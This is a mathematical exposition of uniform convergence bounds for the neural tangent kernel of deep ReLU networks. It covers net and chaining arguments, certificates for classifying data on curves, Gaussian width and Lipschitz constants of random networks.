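Take a network with $L$ hidden layers of $m$ units each. The input is $\alpha^0(x) = x$, layer $\ell$ computes $\alpha^\ell(x) = [W^\ell \alpha^{\ell-1}(x)]_+$, where $[\cdot]_+$ is the ReLU, and the output is $f(x) = W^{L+1}\alpha^L(x)$. With gradients taken with respect to all the weights, the *neural tangent kernel* from the first section is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \langle \nabla f(x), \nabla f(x') \rangle.$$

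Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Let $\zeta_k(x)$ be the difference between the network's output and the correct label after $k$ steps of gradient descent on the squared error. With step size $s$ and training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one small step changes this error to

$$\zeta_{k+1}(x) \approx \zeta_k(x) - \frac{s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Theta_k(x, x_i)\,\zeta_k(x_i).$$

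The $x_i$ are finitely many, but $x$ can be any point of $M$, so the proof needs a uniform guarantee for the kernel.

As the width grows, the kernel at the random initial weights approaches a fixed function, apart from an overall scale. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves this for one hidden layer with the law of large numbers. The guarantee is pointwise because the failure probability applies to each pair of inputs separately, although one width is enough for all pairs in a ball.

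### Switches in a single layer

With one hidden layer, the jumps are easy to count. Let $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i a_i [w_i \cdot x]_+$, with standard normal weight vectors $w_i$ and output weights $a_i = \pm 1$ that stay fixed. The gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $a_i x/\sqrt m$ if the unit is on and zero if it is off, so

$$\Theta(x,x') = (x \cdot x') \times (\text{share of units that are on at both } x \text{ and } x').$$

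For unit vectors at an angle $\nu$, the expected share is $(\pi-\nu)/2\pi$, which is one half for identical inputs and one quarter for perpendicular ones. The actual share is a step function. On a great circle of inputs, each unit switches at two points, so $m$ units divide the circle into $2m$ arcs. The share is constant within an arc and changes by $1/m$ at its end. Two inputs on either side of a switching point can be arbitrarily close, so the share is not Lipschitz.

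We can instead bound how many units switch. If an input $x$ lies within $r$ of a net point $p$, then $w_i \cdot x$ differs from $w_i \cdot p$ by at most $r\|w_i\|$, so unit $i$ can switch only if $|w_i \cdot p| \le r\|w_i\|$. In the earlier example of the 10-dimensional unit sphere in the space of images with $D = 150{,}528$ coordinates, every $\|w_i\|$ is below 400. With $r = 6.4 \times 10^{-6}$, a unit meets this condition with probability 0.2 per cent.

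A union bound over two kinds of event completes the argument. With 53,300 units, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the share within 0.05 of its expected value at all pairs of net points, with probability at least 0.99. The chance that more than 2 per cent of the units are close to switching at a given net point is below $e^{-1000}$, and the net has only about $e^{131}$ points, so this almost certainly happens at none of them. Moving both inputs off the net then changes the share by at most 0.04, which keeps the total error below 0.1. The net is ten times finer than the one used earlier for random Fourier features, which adds about 9,200 units to the number required.

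*Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) proves two uniform bounds of this type for two-layer networks, one for the kernel and one for the share of units near their switching point. If the weights have standard deviation $\kappa$, the share of units whose pre-activation is within $R$ of zero is close to $2R/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\kappa)$ at every network input simultaneously. Training can move each weight vector by at most $R$, so the second bound also limits how many units training can switch.

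### Signals and sensitivities in a deep network

In a deep network, a unit that switches affects every layer before and after it. For the network above, the kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \langle \alpha^L(x), \alpha^L(x')\rangle + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \langle \alpha^\ell(x), \alpha^\ell(x')\rangle\,\langle \beta^\ell(x), \beta^\ell(x')\rangle .$$

The vector $\beta^\ell(x)$ holds the sensitivity of the output to the inputs of the units in layer $\ell+1$. It is a product of the later weight matrices, with zeros for all units that are off. The signals $\alpha^\ell$ are continuous in $x$, but the sensitivities $\beta^\ell$ depend on $x$ only through which units are on, so they stay constant until some unit switches and then jump.

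Buchanan and colleagues first prove concentration for one pair of inputs on the unit sphere. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because which units are active in one layer depends on the weights of all earlier layers. They reveal the weight matrices one layer at a time and write the deviation of $\langle\beta^\ell(x),\beta^\ell(x')\rangle$ from its limit as a sum with one term per layer, plus a small remainder. Given the earlier layers, each term has mean zero and gets its randomness from a single weight matrix. Such a sum is a *martingale* and satisfies concentration inequalities similar to those for sums of independent terms.

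Each layer contributes a relative error of about $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width. Adding the worst cases over $L$ layers would give a total of $L/\sqrt m$, so the width would have to grow with $L^2$. In the martingale argument, the errors have mean zero and partly cancel, so they add up to about $\sqrt{L/m}$ and a width proportional to $L$ is enough.

The limit depends only on the angle $\nu$ between the inputs. One random layer changes this angle to

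$$\varphi(\nu) = \arccos\!\left(\Big(1-\frac{\nu}{\pi}\Big)\cos\nu + \frac{\sin\nu}{\pi}\right),$$

up to small fluctuations. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. After 100 layers the angle is about 5 degrees. The fluctuations shrink along with the angle, because two signals that point in the same direction at one layer do so at all later layers, whatever the weights are. Of the units that are on for $x$, a fraction $1-\nu/\pi$ is also on for $x'$, and each layer multiplies $\langle\beta^\ell(x),\beta^\ell(x')\rangle$ by this fraction at its own angle. Writing $\varphi^{(\ell)}$ for $\varphi$ applied $\ell$ times, the limit is therefore

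$$\Theta^*(\nu) = \frac{m}{2}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\cos\big(\varphi^{(\ell)}(\nu)\big)\prod_{\ell'=\ell}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{\varphi^{(\ell')}(\nu)}{\pi}\right).$$

This equals $mL/2$, its largest value, for identical inputs. In a very deep network it drops to about a quarter of that over angles of order $1/L$, so the peak narrows as depth grows.

### Few units can switch near a net point

To cover all pairs, Buchanan and colleagues use a net of radius $r = m^{-3}D^{-1/2}$ on $M$. For a network with ten layers of a million units and images with 150,528 coordinates, $r$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{-21}$. This is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, but its cost is moderate. The metric entropy of the net is at most $3d\log(C_M m D)$, where $C_M$ depends on the size and curvature of the manifold. For the 10-dimensional sphere it is about 485, compared with 131 in the single-layer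 example. (The theorem itself needs a much greater width than a million, but these figures show the orders of magnitude.)

In the proof, a unit is *risky* at a net point $p$ if its input there is at most $b$ in absolute value, and *stable* otherwise. The threshold $b$ is of order $m^{-3}$, while a typical unit's input is of order $m^{-1/2}$. With $b = m^{-3}$, the expected number of risky units at one net point, out of ten million units, is below $10^{-8}$. A union bound over the $e^{485}$ net points rules out more than about two dozen risky units at any point, though it cannot rule out that a few points have some.

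What remains is to show that stable units do not switch anywhere within distance $r$ of $p$. This is an induction over the layers. Suppose that in all earlier layers no unit's input has changed by more than $b$, so that only risky units have switched. The input of a unit in the next layer can then change for two reasons:

- The move from $p$ to $x$ passes through the stable units, which act as a fixed linear map. The resulting change is at most of order $r(1+\sqrt{D/m})$, and the choice of $r$ keeps it below $b/2$.
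- The outputs of earlier risky units have changed, each by at most $b$. If there are at most $q$ of them, they contribute at most of order $b\sqrt{q^3/m}$, which is also below $b/2$ when $m$ is large compared with $q^3$.

The total is at most $b$, which is too small to switch a stable unit. Since the bound is the same at every layer, the errors do not build up with depth. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers would instead give a factor exponential in $L$.

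Near each net point $p$, then, the list of active units can differ from the list at $p$ only at a few risky units. It is enough to control the sensitivities for each possible list, but the risky units depend on the weights, so the proof cannot fix them in advance. It therefore takes a union bound over every set of at most $q$ units and every way of setting them on or off. In the example, with two dozen units among ten million, the logarithm of the number of choices is roughly 350, far below the exponents in the available concentration bounds, which are of order $m/L$, or 100,000. For all on-off patterns of the whole network, the logarithm would be about 7 million, too large for those bounds.

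For any $x$ near a net point $p$, the union bound already covers the sensitivity vector $\beta^\ell(x)$, so extending the estimate from $p$ to $x$ no longer requires a Lipschitz bound on the sensitivities. The signals $\alpha^\ell$ and the limit $\Theta^*$ are continuous and hardly change at such a small radius.

### The uniform bound

The result is Theorem 2 of Buchanan and colleagues. Let $M$ be a $d$-dimensional manifold without boundary in the unit sphere, and let the width be at least $C_1 L d^4\log^4(C_M D L)$. Then with probability at least $1 - m^{-10}$, every pair of points in $M$ satisfies

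$$|\Theta(x,x') - \Theta^*(\nu)| \le C_2\sqrt{m L^3 d^4 \log^4(C_M m D)} .$$

The right side grows with $m$, but so does the kernel. Dividing by the maximum $mL/2$ gives a relative error of order

$$d^2\,\sqrt{\frac{L}{m}}\;\log^2(C_M m D).$$

A relative error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires a width of order $L d^4/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms. The number of coordinates appears only inside the logarithm, as it does for random features. Buchanan and colleagues believe that the scaling with width and depth is essentially optimal, and cite variance calculations by Hanin and Nica as heuristic evidence.

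The dependence on $d$ is much worse than in the basic argument, where the width is linear in $d$. For $L = 10$, $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the images of the example, setting the unspecified constants to 1 gives about $10^{14}$ units per layer, compared with 53,300 for the single hidden layer above. The difference comes from the concentration inequalities rather than the manifold, since both arguments use a net whose metric entropy is proportional to $d$. For a failure probability of $e^{-q}$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error proportional to $\sqrt{q/m}$, while the bound for the sensitivities of a deep network gives an error proportional to $q^2\sqrt{L/m}$ for a similar probability. The union bound requires $q$ to be of order $d\log(C_M m D)$, and solving for the width then gives the fourth power of $d$ and of the logarithm. A concentration inequality with lighter tails would reduce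 both powers.

### From the kernel to a trained classifier

In the *multiple manifold problem* from the first section, the two classes are labeled $+1$ and $-1$ and lie on disjoint manifolds in the unit sphere. Buchanan and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that gradient descent separates two curves, but the proof needs more than control of the initial kernel.

To see what else it takes, replace the average over training inputs by the average over the curves, and keep the kernel at its initial value. The error then evolves linearly. Write $\Theta[g]$ for the function whose value at $x$ is the average of $\Theta(x,x')g(x')$ over $x'$. In these terms

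$$\zeta_{k+1} = \zeta_k - s\,\Theta[\zeta_k].$$

The component of the error along an eigenfunction of this map with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1 - s\lambda$ at each step. Some eigenvalues are very close to zero, so an initial error with large components along their eigenfunctions would take very long to disappear. Calculating the eigenfunctions for general curves is intractable.

A *certificate* avoids the calculation. It is a function $g$ of small norm with $\Theta[g] \approx \zeta_0$. If the equality is exact, the component of $\zeta_0$ for the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $\lambda$ times the corresponding component $g_\lambda$ of $g$, so it is small wherever $\lambda$ is. After $k$ steps it is at most

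$$\lambda e^{-ks\lambda}\,|g_\lambda| \le \frac{|g_\lambda|}{e\,ks},$$

whatever $\lambda$ is. Theorem 1 requires a certificate with a norm of order $1/m$ and a misfit of order $1/L$, up to logarithms and factors for the data density. It stops training after $L^{39/44}/(ms)$ steps, when this estimate is of order $L^{-39/44}$. It stops there because the longer the network trains, the further its kernel moves from the initial one.

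So far the error is small only on average over the curves. The proof also bounds how steeply the error can vary along a curve. If the error were as large as 1 at some point, it would be at least one half on a stretch around that point, and the average could not be so small. The error is therefore below 1 everywhere, so every predicted label has the right sign.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem holds for a width of order

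$$L^{99}\log^9(1/\delta)\log^{18}(LD)$$

and at least $L^{10}$ training samples. The required number of samples does not depend on the width, and extra samples do not force the network to be wider, as they do in many other convergence proofs. The depth has to be at least a constant times the square of the maximum curvature of the curves, with a further factor that grows as they come closer to crossing themselves.

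Depth also determines whether a certificate exists. The kernel's peak at zero angle narrows as the network gets deeper, and once it is narrow compared with the gap between the classes, training can change the output at a point on one curve with little effect on the other. For two parallel circles around a common axis, a depth equal to a constant divided by the angle between them is enough, with a width of order $L^5$ up to logarithms. The geometry of the data therefore matters much more here than in the covering bounds. Halving a small gap between the circles doubles this depth, which multiplies the width in Theorem 1 by $2^{99}$, while halving the reach of a manifold adds only a constant per dimension to its metric entropy.

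### Certificates for general curves

*Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves* (Wang, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) constructs certificates for a much larger class of curves. Its theorem covers two disjoint closed curves that do not cross themselves and have five continuous derivatives. The curves must also fit into a spherical cap of radius $\pi/2$, which excludes opposite points. Images with non-negative brightness values satisfy this condition. The curves may otherwise wind around each other in any way, even if no plane can separate them.

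Three numbers describe how difficult a pair of curves is. The first is the maximum curvature $\kappa$, measured as the deviation from a great circle. The second is the smallest angle between two points that lie on different curves or far apart along the same curve. Like the reach, it is small when the curves nearly touch each other or themselves.

The last one, which Wang and colleagues call the clover number, is a covering number that counts how often a curve returns to the same neighbourhood. For a curve with $\kappa = 1$ and a point $x$, the set to be covered contains all points within an angle of 0.21 of $x$ that are either on the other curve or at least 0.22 away from $x$ along the same curve. The clover number is the number of balls of radius 0.71 needed to cover this set for the worst choice of $x$. Distance within the balls is measured along the curves, so a tightly wound spiral needs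 many balls even though its strands are close together in space. Many strands near one point make the problem harder because the kernel links the errors on all of them.

Wang and colleagues prove that a certificate exists if the network is deep enough relative to these quantities. When the kernel's peak is narrow, the kernel acts on each short stretch of curve almost as it would on a straight line, where its effect depends only on the distance between points. Such an operator has a stable inverse on smooth functions, which yields $g$. Gradient descent then separates the two curves, with a width and a number of samples that are polynomial in the depth. Theorem 1 therefore no longer needs the certificate assumption for these curves. Theorem 2 holds for manifolds of any dimension, but both classification theorems are about curves.

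### Widths of order $L^{99}$

Taken literally, the conditions of Theorem 1 require networks far too large to build. For curves of images with 150,528 coordinates, the depth must be at least a constant times the 24th power of a logarithm. If all unspecified constants equal 1, this is about $7 \times 10^{25}$ layers, and the 99th power of that depth gives a width above $10^{2500}$.

Buchanan and colleagues reply that the scaling is suboptimal because their proof treats every change in the kernel during training as if it harmed generalization as much as its size allows. They measure the change by the largest difference, over all pairs of points, between the kernel at any time during training and the initial kernel. They expect an analysis accounting for how training improves the network's internal features to give more realistic requirements.

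The other parts of their paper support this account of the exponent. A width linear in the depth controls the initial kernel, and a width of order $L^5$ provides the certificate for the circles. Only the bound on the changes during training needs a much larger width. The paper bounds these changes, relative to the kernel, by a power of $L$ times $m^{-c}$, where $c$ is a small constant. If that power is $L^p$, keeping the bound small requires $m \ge L^{p/c}$, and because $c$ is small, the exponent $p/c$ is large even when $p$ is moderate. With $p = 8$ and $c = 1/12$, for example, it is 96.

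The reply does not explain the 24th power of the logarithm in the depth condition. It also does not settle whether useful networks train in the regime where the kernel hardly changes, which is a question for the section on trained networks.

### Newer bounds for the whole input space

More recent work has mostly sought kernel bounds that hold on the whole unit sphere or a ball in $D$ dimensions, for use in theorems about average error. Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Overparametrized Multi-layer Neural Networks*, prove uniform convergence for the contributions of all layers, not just the last. A key step is again to count on-off patterns, and they show that the number is only polynomial in $m$, rather than the $2^{mL}$ possible in principle for a network with $mL$ units. Their error bound, of order $C^L m^{-1/6}\sqrt D$ for a constant $C > 1$, and the required width both grow exponentially with the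 depth.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponential factor with a polynomial one, giving a bound of order $m^{-1/6}\sqrt{DL}$ that holds once the width is of order $DL^3$. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) makes a similar improvement for networks whose weights have moved a limited distance from their initial values. Earlier bounds without the exponential factor applied only at the training inputs, and this paper extends them to every input.

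The exponent $1/6$ comes from the number of units that switch on or off. Suppose that training changes a layer's weights by a total of $R$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and that the inputs of its $m$ units are of order 1. For any threshold $b$, a unit that switches either had an input within $b$ of zero or had its input change by more than $b$. The first group has on the order of $bm$ units. The second has at most $R^2/b^2$, because the squared input changes add up to at most $R^2$. The two bounds are equal at $b = (R^2/m)^{1/3}$, so a share of order $b$ can switch. The gradient changes in proportion to the square root of this share, which is $R^{1/3}/m^{1/6}$.

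The rate improves for networks with smooth activation functions, which have no switches. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* that such networks have a uniform error of order $C^L\sqrt{D\log^2(m)/m}$. Halving the error takes about four times the width, compared with 64 times at the rate $m^{-1/6}$. The bound still has a factor exponential in depth, so the better rate is useful mainly for networks of moderate depth.

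Part of a ReLU kernel can also be free of jumps. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026) studies a two-layer kernel that averages products of the units' outputs rather than products of their on-off states. These outputs are continuous, and the uniform error is of order $\sqrt{D\log(m)/m}$.

Most of these bounds concern the network at initialization. The available rate for the kernel throughout training is slower. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses an earlier result for fully connected ReLU networks that gives an error of order $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\log m}$ for all training times and all pairs of inputs in a bounded region. At this rate, halving the error requires more than 4,000 times the width.

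That result assumes mirrored initialization, which pairs each unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, so that the untrained network outputs zero everywhere. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) extends the uniform convergence to ordinary random initialization. It describes the standard proof as a net argument that combines convergence at each pair of points with continuity of both kernels, and notes that the initialization affects only the convergence at each pair. The kernel of a finite-width ReLU network jumps, so its continuity can only be approximate.

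The theorems that use these bounds are about average error, but their proofs need a bound on the kernel error that holds uniformly over inputs. The two papers by Zhou and colleagues compare the trained network with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel. The finite and infinite kernels define different function spaces, so the average difference between their predictions is hard to bound directly. The papers bound the largest difference instead. After $T$ steps of size $s$, it is at most of order $(sT)^2$ times the largest kernel error.

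Deep networks therefore reach the best possible rate for the expected squared error above that of an ideal predictor, which is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ for $n$ samples, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the target function and $\gamma$ the capacity of the kernel's function space. For $\beta = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. In Zhou and colleagues' theorem for smooth activations, the width is then of order $C^L D\,n^{5/2}$, up to logarithms. For 10,000 samples, $n^{5/2}$ alone is $10^{10}$.

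Compared with Theorem 1 of Buchanan and colleagues, these theorems allow general target functions and inputs of any dimension, but the width they require grows with the number of samples, and they do not guarantee a correct output at every input. Their kernel bounds also contain a factor of $\sqrt D$ outside any logarithm. The metric entropy of the full sphere would produce a factor of this form, so a net on a low-dimensional manifold would probably replace $D$ with $d$ times a logarithm, as it does in Theorem 2.

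## Sharper bounds from nets at many scales, and how tight they are

All the uniform bounds so far contain a logarithm that comes from the radius of the net. In the image example for random Fourier features, with inputs on a 10-dimensional sphere, this logarithm was about 10.8 for each dimension of each input in a pair. *Chaining*, which uses nets at many radii instead of one, replaces the logarithm with a constant that depends on neither the accuracy nor the number of coordinates.

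### What a single net wastes

The union bound adds the failure probabilities of all net points, even when the failures tend to occur together. In the example, neighbouring net points are about $10^{-4}$ apart. With 176,000 features, the kernel error at a typical pair of inputs is about 0.002, and moving one input to a neighbouring net point changes that error by less than 0.1%. So if the error is small at one point, it is almost certainly small at the next.

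The step from net points to their neighbours is also wasteful, because it assumes that the error can change by $390h$ when the difference $x - y$ moves by $h$. For a fixed move $u$ of length $h$, feature $i$ changes by at most $|w_i \cdot u|$, where $w_i \cdot u$ is a normal random variable with standard deviation $h$. The average of 176,000 independent changes therefore has a typical size of at most $h/420$. A net fine enough for a slope of 390 is far finer than necessary for most of the set.

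### Chaining

Let $E(x)$ be the error at $x$, and suppose that for any two points $x$ and $y$ at distance $h$, the difference $E(x) - E(y)$ has Gaussian tails with standard deviation at most $h/\sqrt m$. Suppose also that all of $M$ lies within distance $\Delta$ of a starting point $x_0$. For each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, take a net of $M$ at radius $r_k = \Delta/2^k$. Link every point of each net to a nearest point of the next coarser net, and link the points of the coarsest net to $x_0$.

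Following the links from $x_0$ to finer and finer nets leads as close as we like to any input $x$, so $E(x) - E(x_0)$ is the sum of the changes along the way. At radius $r_k$ there are $N(M, r_k)$ links, each of length at most $2r_k$. The largest of $n$ random quantities with Gaussian tails and standard deviation $s$ is on average at most $s\sqrt{2\log n}$. The largest change over all links at radius $r_k$ is therefore on average at most

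$$\frac{2r_k}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{2\log N(M, r_k)}.$$

Between $r_k/2$ and $r_k$ the covering number is at least $N(M, r_k)$, so we can replace the sum over $k$ with an integral:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x \in M}\big(E(x) - E(x_0)\big) \le \frac{4\sqrt 2}{\sqrt m}\int_0^{\Delta/2}\sqrt{\log N(M, r)}\,dr.$$

This is a form of *Dudley's inequality*. Richard Dudley published work on this integral in 1967 and later pointed out that V. N. Sudakov had first stated and proved the result.

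For a set with $N(M, r) \le (C/r)^d$, the integral equals $\sqrt d$ times a number that depends only on $C$ and $\Delta$, which is 0.82 for $C = 3$ and $\Delta = 1$. As the nets get finer, the logarithm grows, but the links shrink much faster. Between radius $1/2$ and radius $1/1024$, the metric entropy per dimension rises from 1.8 to 8.0 while the links become 512 times shorter, so the finer net contributes about 240 times less to the sum.

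A concentration inequality for the largest error then adds a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/m}$. A uniform error of $\varepsilon$ therefore needs a width of order

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

while a single net needs $d\log(\Lambda/\varepsilon)$ in place of $d$. The Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ has disappeared because the argument uses only typical changes between fixed points.

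### Random Fourier features without the logarithm

Rahimi and Recht's single net gives a uniform error of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/m}$ for $m$ features. Sriperumbudur and Szabó improve this to $1/\sqrt m$, the same rate as for a single pair of inputs, by applying Dudley's inequality to the cosines as functions of the random weight. They note that probabilists had already shown this rate to be optimal for the equivalent problem of estimating a distribution's Fourier transform from samples.

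They also describe their dependence on the diameter of the input region as logarithmic, where the earlier bound was linear. That comparison uses a simplified form of Rahimi and Recht's result. Solving the original failure probability for $m$ gives

$$m \approx \frac{4(D+2)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\log\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\varepsilon} + \text{const}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the diameter and $\sigma^2$ the mean squared length of a weight vector, so the diameter was already inside a logarithm. What chaining removes is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

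The chaining bound has large constants. For inputs in a ball of diameter 2 in image space, Sriperumbudur and Szabó's theorem requires about $5 \times 10^{11}$ features for an error of 0.1, while the best single-net formula in the earlier section requires 860 million. With the published constants, the chaining bound would fall below Rahimi and Recht's only for errors near $10^{-1870}$.

A direct calculation for the 10-dimensional sphere gives a less extreme result. If the changes in the error had exactly Gaussian tails, the inequality with its factor of $4\sqrt2$ would give about 174,000 features for an average largest error of 0.1. The simplest single-net argument gives almost the same number, 176,000, but its most careful version gives 38,000. Combining the two methods lowers this to about 26,000, using a net of radius 0.05 for the differences $x - y$, with 90 per cent of the allowed error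 at its points and a chain at smaller scales for the rest. This calculation does not depend on the number of pixels.

### Gaussian width

Dudley's inequality leads to a measure of size that does not mention nets. The *Gaussian width* of a set $T$ is

$$w(T) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x \in T}\, g \cdot x,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. For two points of $T$, the difference $g\cdot x - g \cdot y$ has standard deviation $\|x-y\|$, so Dudley's integral bounds $w(T)$ from above. A unit circle has width 1.25 in any number of dimensions, a unit ball in $d$ dimensions has width close to $\sqrt d$, and $n$ points of length at most 1 have width at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

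*Sudakov's inequality* gives a bound in the other direction. For some universal constant $c > 0$ and every radius $r$,

$$w(T) \ge c\,r\sqrt{\log N(T, r)}.$$

Dudley's bound adds up the contributions from all radii, while Sudakov's uses only the largest contribution. Both are of order $\sqrt d$ for the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, but they can differ greatly on other sets. For example, the points $e_k/\sqrt{1+\log k}$, where $e_k$ is the unit vector along axis $k$ of an infinite-dimensional space, form a set of finite width, but its metric entropy grows like $1/r^2$, so Dudley's integral diverges. On a smooth manifold of fixed dimension $d$, the entropy grows only like $d\log(1/r)$, so the integral always converges.

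For random projections, the relevant set consists of all chords of $M$ after rescaling them to length 1, because the goal is a relative error. The number of projections needed is of order $w^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $w$ is the width of this set. Iwen and Roach restate a bound on it in terms of the geometry of $M$:

$$w \le 8\sqrt 2\,\sqrt{\log\beta + 4d},$$

where $\beta$ is the count from the earlier section on random projections, built from the volume, the reach and $d$.

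For the 10-dimensional unit sphere, the formula gives a width of 123. The sphere's chords point in every direction of the surrounding 11-dimensional space, so the true width is that of the unit sphere itself, 3.24. The number of projections is proportional to the square of the width, so the formula overestimates it by a factor of about 1,400. Standard bounds on the singular values of Gaussian matrices show that 4,300 projections preserve all distances on this sphere to within 10 per cent with probability 0.99, compared with 64,000 from the single-net calculation.

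Gaussian width also helps with points off $M$. Iwen and Roach construct a map into a number of dimensions of order $(\log\beta + 4d)/\varepsilon^2$ that preserves the distance from every point of $M$ to every point of the whole space. Such a map has to be nonlinear, because a linear map into fewer dimensions sends some direction to zero. The map lets a nearest-neighbour classifier work on compressed data even when the test inputs lie off the manifold.

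### Lipschitz constants of random ReLU networks

Recent work has used chaining to determine how steep a deep random ReLU network can be at its worst input. The network has $L$ hidden layers of $m$ units and standard normal output weights. Its hidden weights have variance $2/m$, so each layer preserves the length of its input on average. The papers below cover the whole input space, so their dimension is the full input dimension $D$, which they write as $d$.

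The Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ of such a network is its largest gradient length. To bound it, we fix all the weights except those of the output layer. Let $T$ be the set of directional derivatives of the last hidden layer, taken over all inputs $x$ and all unit directions $z$. Then $\Lambda$ is the largest inner product of the output weights with a point of $T$. The output weights form a Gaussian vector, so $\Lambda$ is about as large as the Gaussian width of $T$.

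Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, covered $T$ by counting the on-off patterns of the units. At most $(em/(D+1))^{L(D+1)}$ patterns occur, and within one pattern a net over the directions $z$ is enough. For one hidden layer they proved that $\Lambda$ is of order $\sqrt D$, with matching upper and lower bounds. For deeper networks their upper bound is

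$$\Lambda \le C\,(3\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{D\log\frac{em}{D+1}},$$

while their lower bound stays at $\sqrt D/4$.

The exponential factor comes from the radius of $T$, which Geuchen and colleagues bound by multiplying the largest stretching factors of all the layers. A real signal almost never points in the direction that the next random matrix stretches most. The number of patterns matters much less. With $L = 10$, a million units per layer and $D = 1{,}000$, the patterns contribute a factor of only about 9, whereas $(3\sqrt 2)^{10}$ is 1.9 million.

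For wide networks without biases, a single net avoids the product. If its radius is a power of $1/m$, as in the kernel proof of Buchanan and colleagues, its metric entropy is of order $D\log m$, which leads to a bound of order $\sqrt{D\log m}$. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, whose latest version dates from October 2026, replace the width with the depth and show that nothing better is possible:

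$$\Lambda \asymp \sqrt{D\log(eL)},$$

where $\asymp$ means equality up to constant factors, for networks without biases whose width is at least of order $DL^6\log(eL)$.

| Method | Upper bound on $\Lambda$, up to constants | Width required, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Counting patterns | $C^L\sqrt{D\log(m/D)}$ | $D$ |
| Single net | $\sqrt{D\log m}$ | $D^4L$ |
| Chaining | $\sqrt{D\log(eL)}$ | $DL^4$ |

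The gradient at an input fixed in advance already has length of order $\sqrt D$, so the bound for the worst input is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(eL)}$, about 2.4 for a hundred layers.

Dirksen and colleagues use different covering bounds at different radii. For $\gamma$ above $\gamma_0 = 1/\sqrt{L\log(m/D)}$, a net of the input sphere with radius of order $(\gamma/L)^2$, up to logarithms, yields a net of radius $\gamma$ for $T$, with entropy of order $D\log(L/\gamma)$. These radii contribute $\sqrt{D\log(eL)}$ to Dudley's sum. Below $\gamma_0$, the proof goes back to counting patterns, which gives an entropy of order $LD\log(m/D)$. That would be too large for a single-net argument, but Dudley's sum multiplies its square root by $\gamma_0$, and the product is only $\sqrt D$.

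### Hyperplanes and switching units

To turn a net of inputs into a net of $T$, the proof must bound how many units switch when the input moves a little. In the first layer, unit $i$ switches when the input crosses the hyperplane $w_i \cdot x = 0$, so the units that switch between $x$ and $y$ are exactly those whose hyperplanes separate the two points. The $m$ hyperplanes cut the input sphere into cells, an arrangement called a *random hyperplane tessellation*. For a fixed pair at a small distance $h$, each hyperplane separates the two points with probability about $h/\pi$.

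Dirksen and colleagues use a version that holds for all pairs at once. Let $K$ be a subset of the unit sphere and $q$ a small share of units. With probability at least $1 - e^{-cqm}$, at most $qm$ hyperplanes separate any two points of $K$ closer together than $r$, where $r$ is of order $q/\sqrt{\log(1/q)}$, provided that

$$m \ge C\max\left\{\frac{\log(e\,N(K, r))}{q},\ \frac{w(K_{2r})^2}{q^3}\right\},$$

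with $K_{2r}$ the set of chords of $K$ no longer than $2r$.

A hyperplane can separate $x$ from its net point $p$ only if $w_i \cdot p$ is small or $w_i\cdot(x-p)$ is large. The metric entropy controls the number of units with small $w_i \cdot p$, and the Gaussian width of the short chords controls the number with large $w_i\cdot(x-p)$. The previous section's single-layer argument used the worst case for every unit, so a share of 2 per cent required a radius of $6.4\times10^{-6}$. Here the radius is of order 0.01, with no factor of $\sqrt D$.

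The lemma depends on $K$ only through its covering number and the width of its short chords, so it works equally well for a low-dimensional $K$. A low-dimensional $K$ cannot reduce the Lipschitz constant over all of $\mathbb{R}^D$, since a single gradient has length $\sqrt D$. The gradient's component along a fixed tangent plane of dimension $d$ is only about $\sqrt d$ long, or 3.2 instead of 388 in the image example. A version of the theorem for slopes along a manifold would probably have $d$ in place of $D$, with extra terms for the manifold's volume and reach.

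### Why the logarithm of the depth is real

For the matching lower bound, Dirksen and colleagues use Sudakov's inequality. They fix a direction $\nu$ and take inputs on the unit sphere perpendicular to $\nu$, about $1/L$ apart. The logarithm of the number of such inputs is of order $D\log(eL)$. At each input they measure how the last hidden layer responds to a small step along $\nu$, and they prove that the responses at any two of the inputs differ by at least a constant. Sudakov's inequality at this constant radius gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{D\log(eL)}$ on the width. In a deep network, inputs that far apart have largely unrelated gradients, which is also why the neural tangent kernel has a peak of width about $1/L$.

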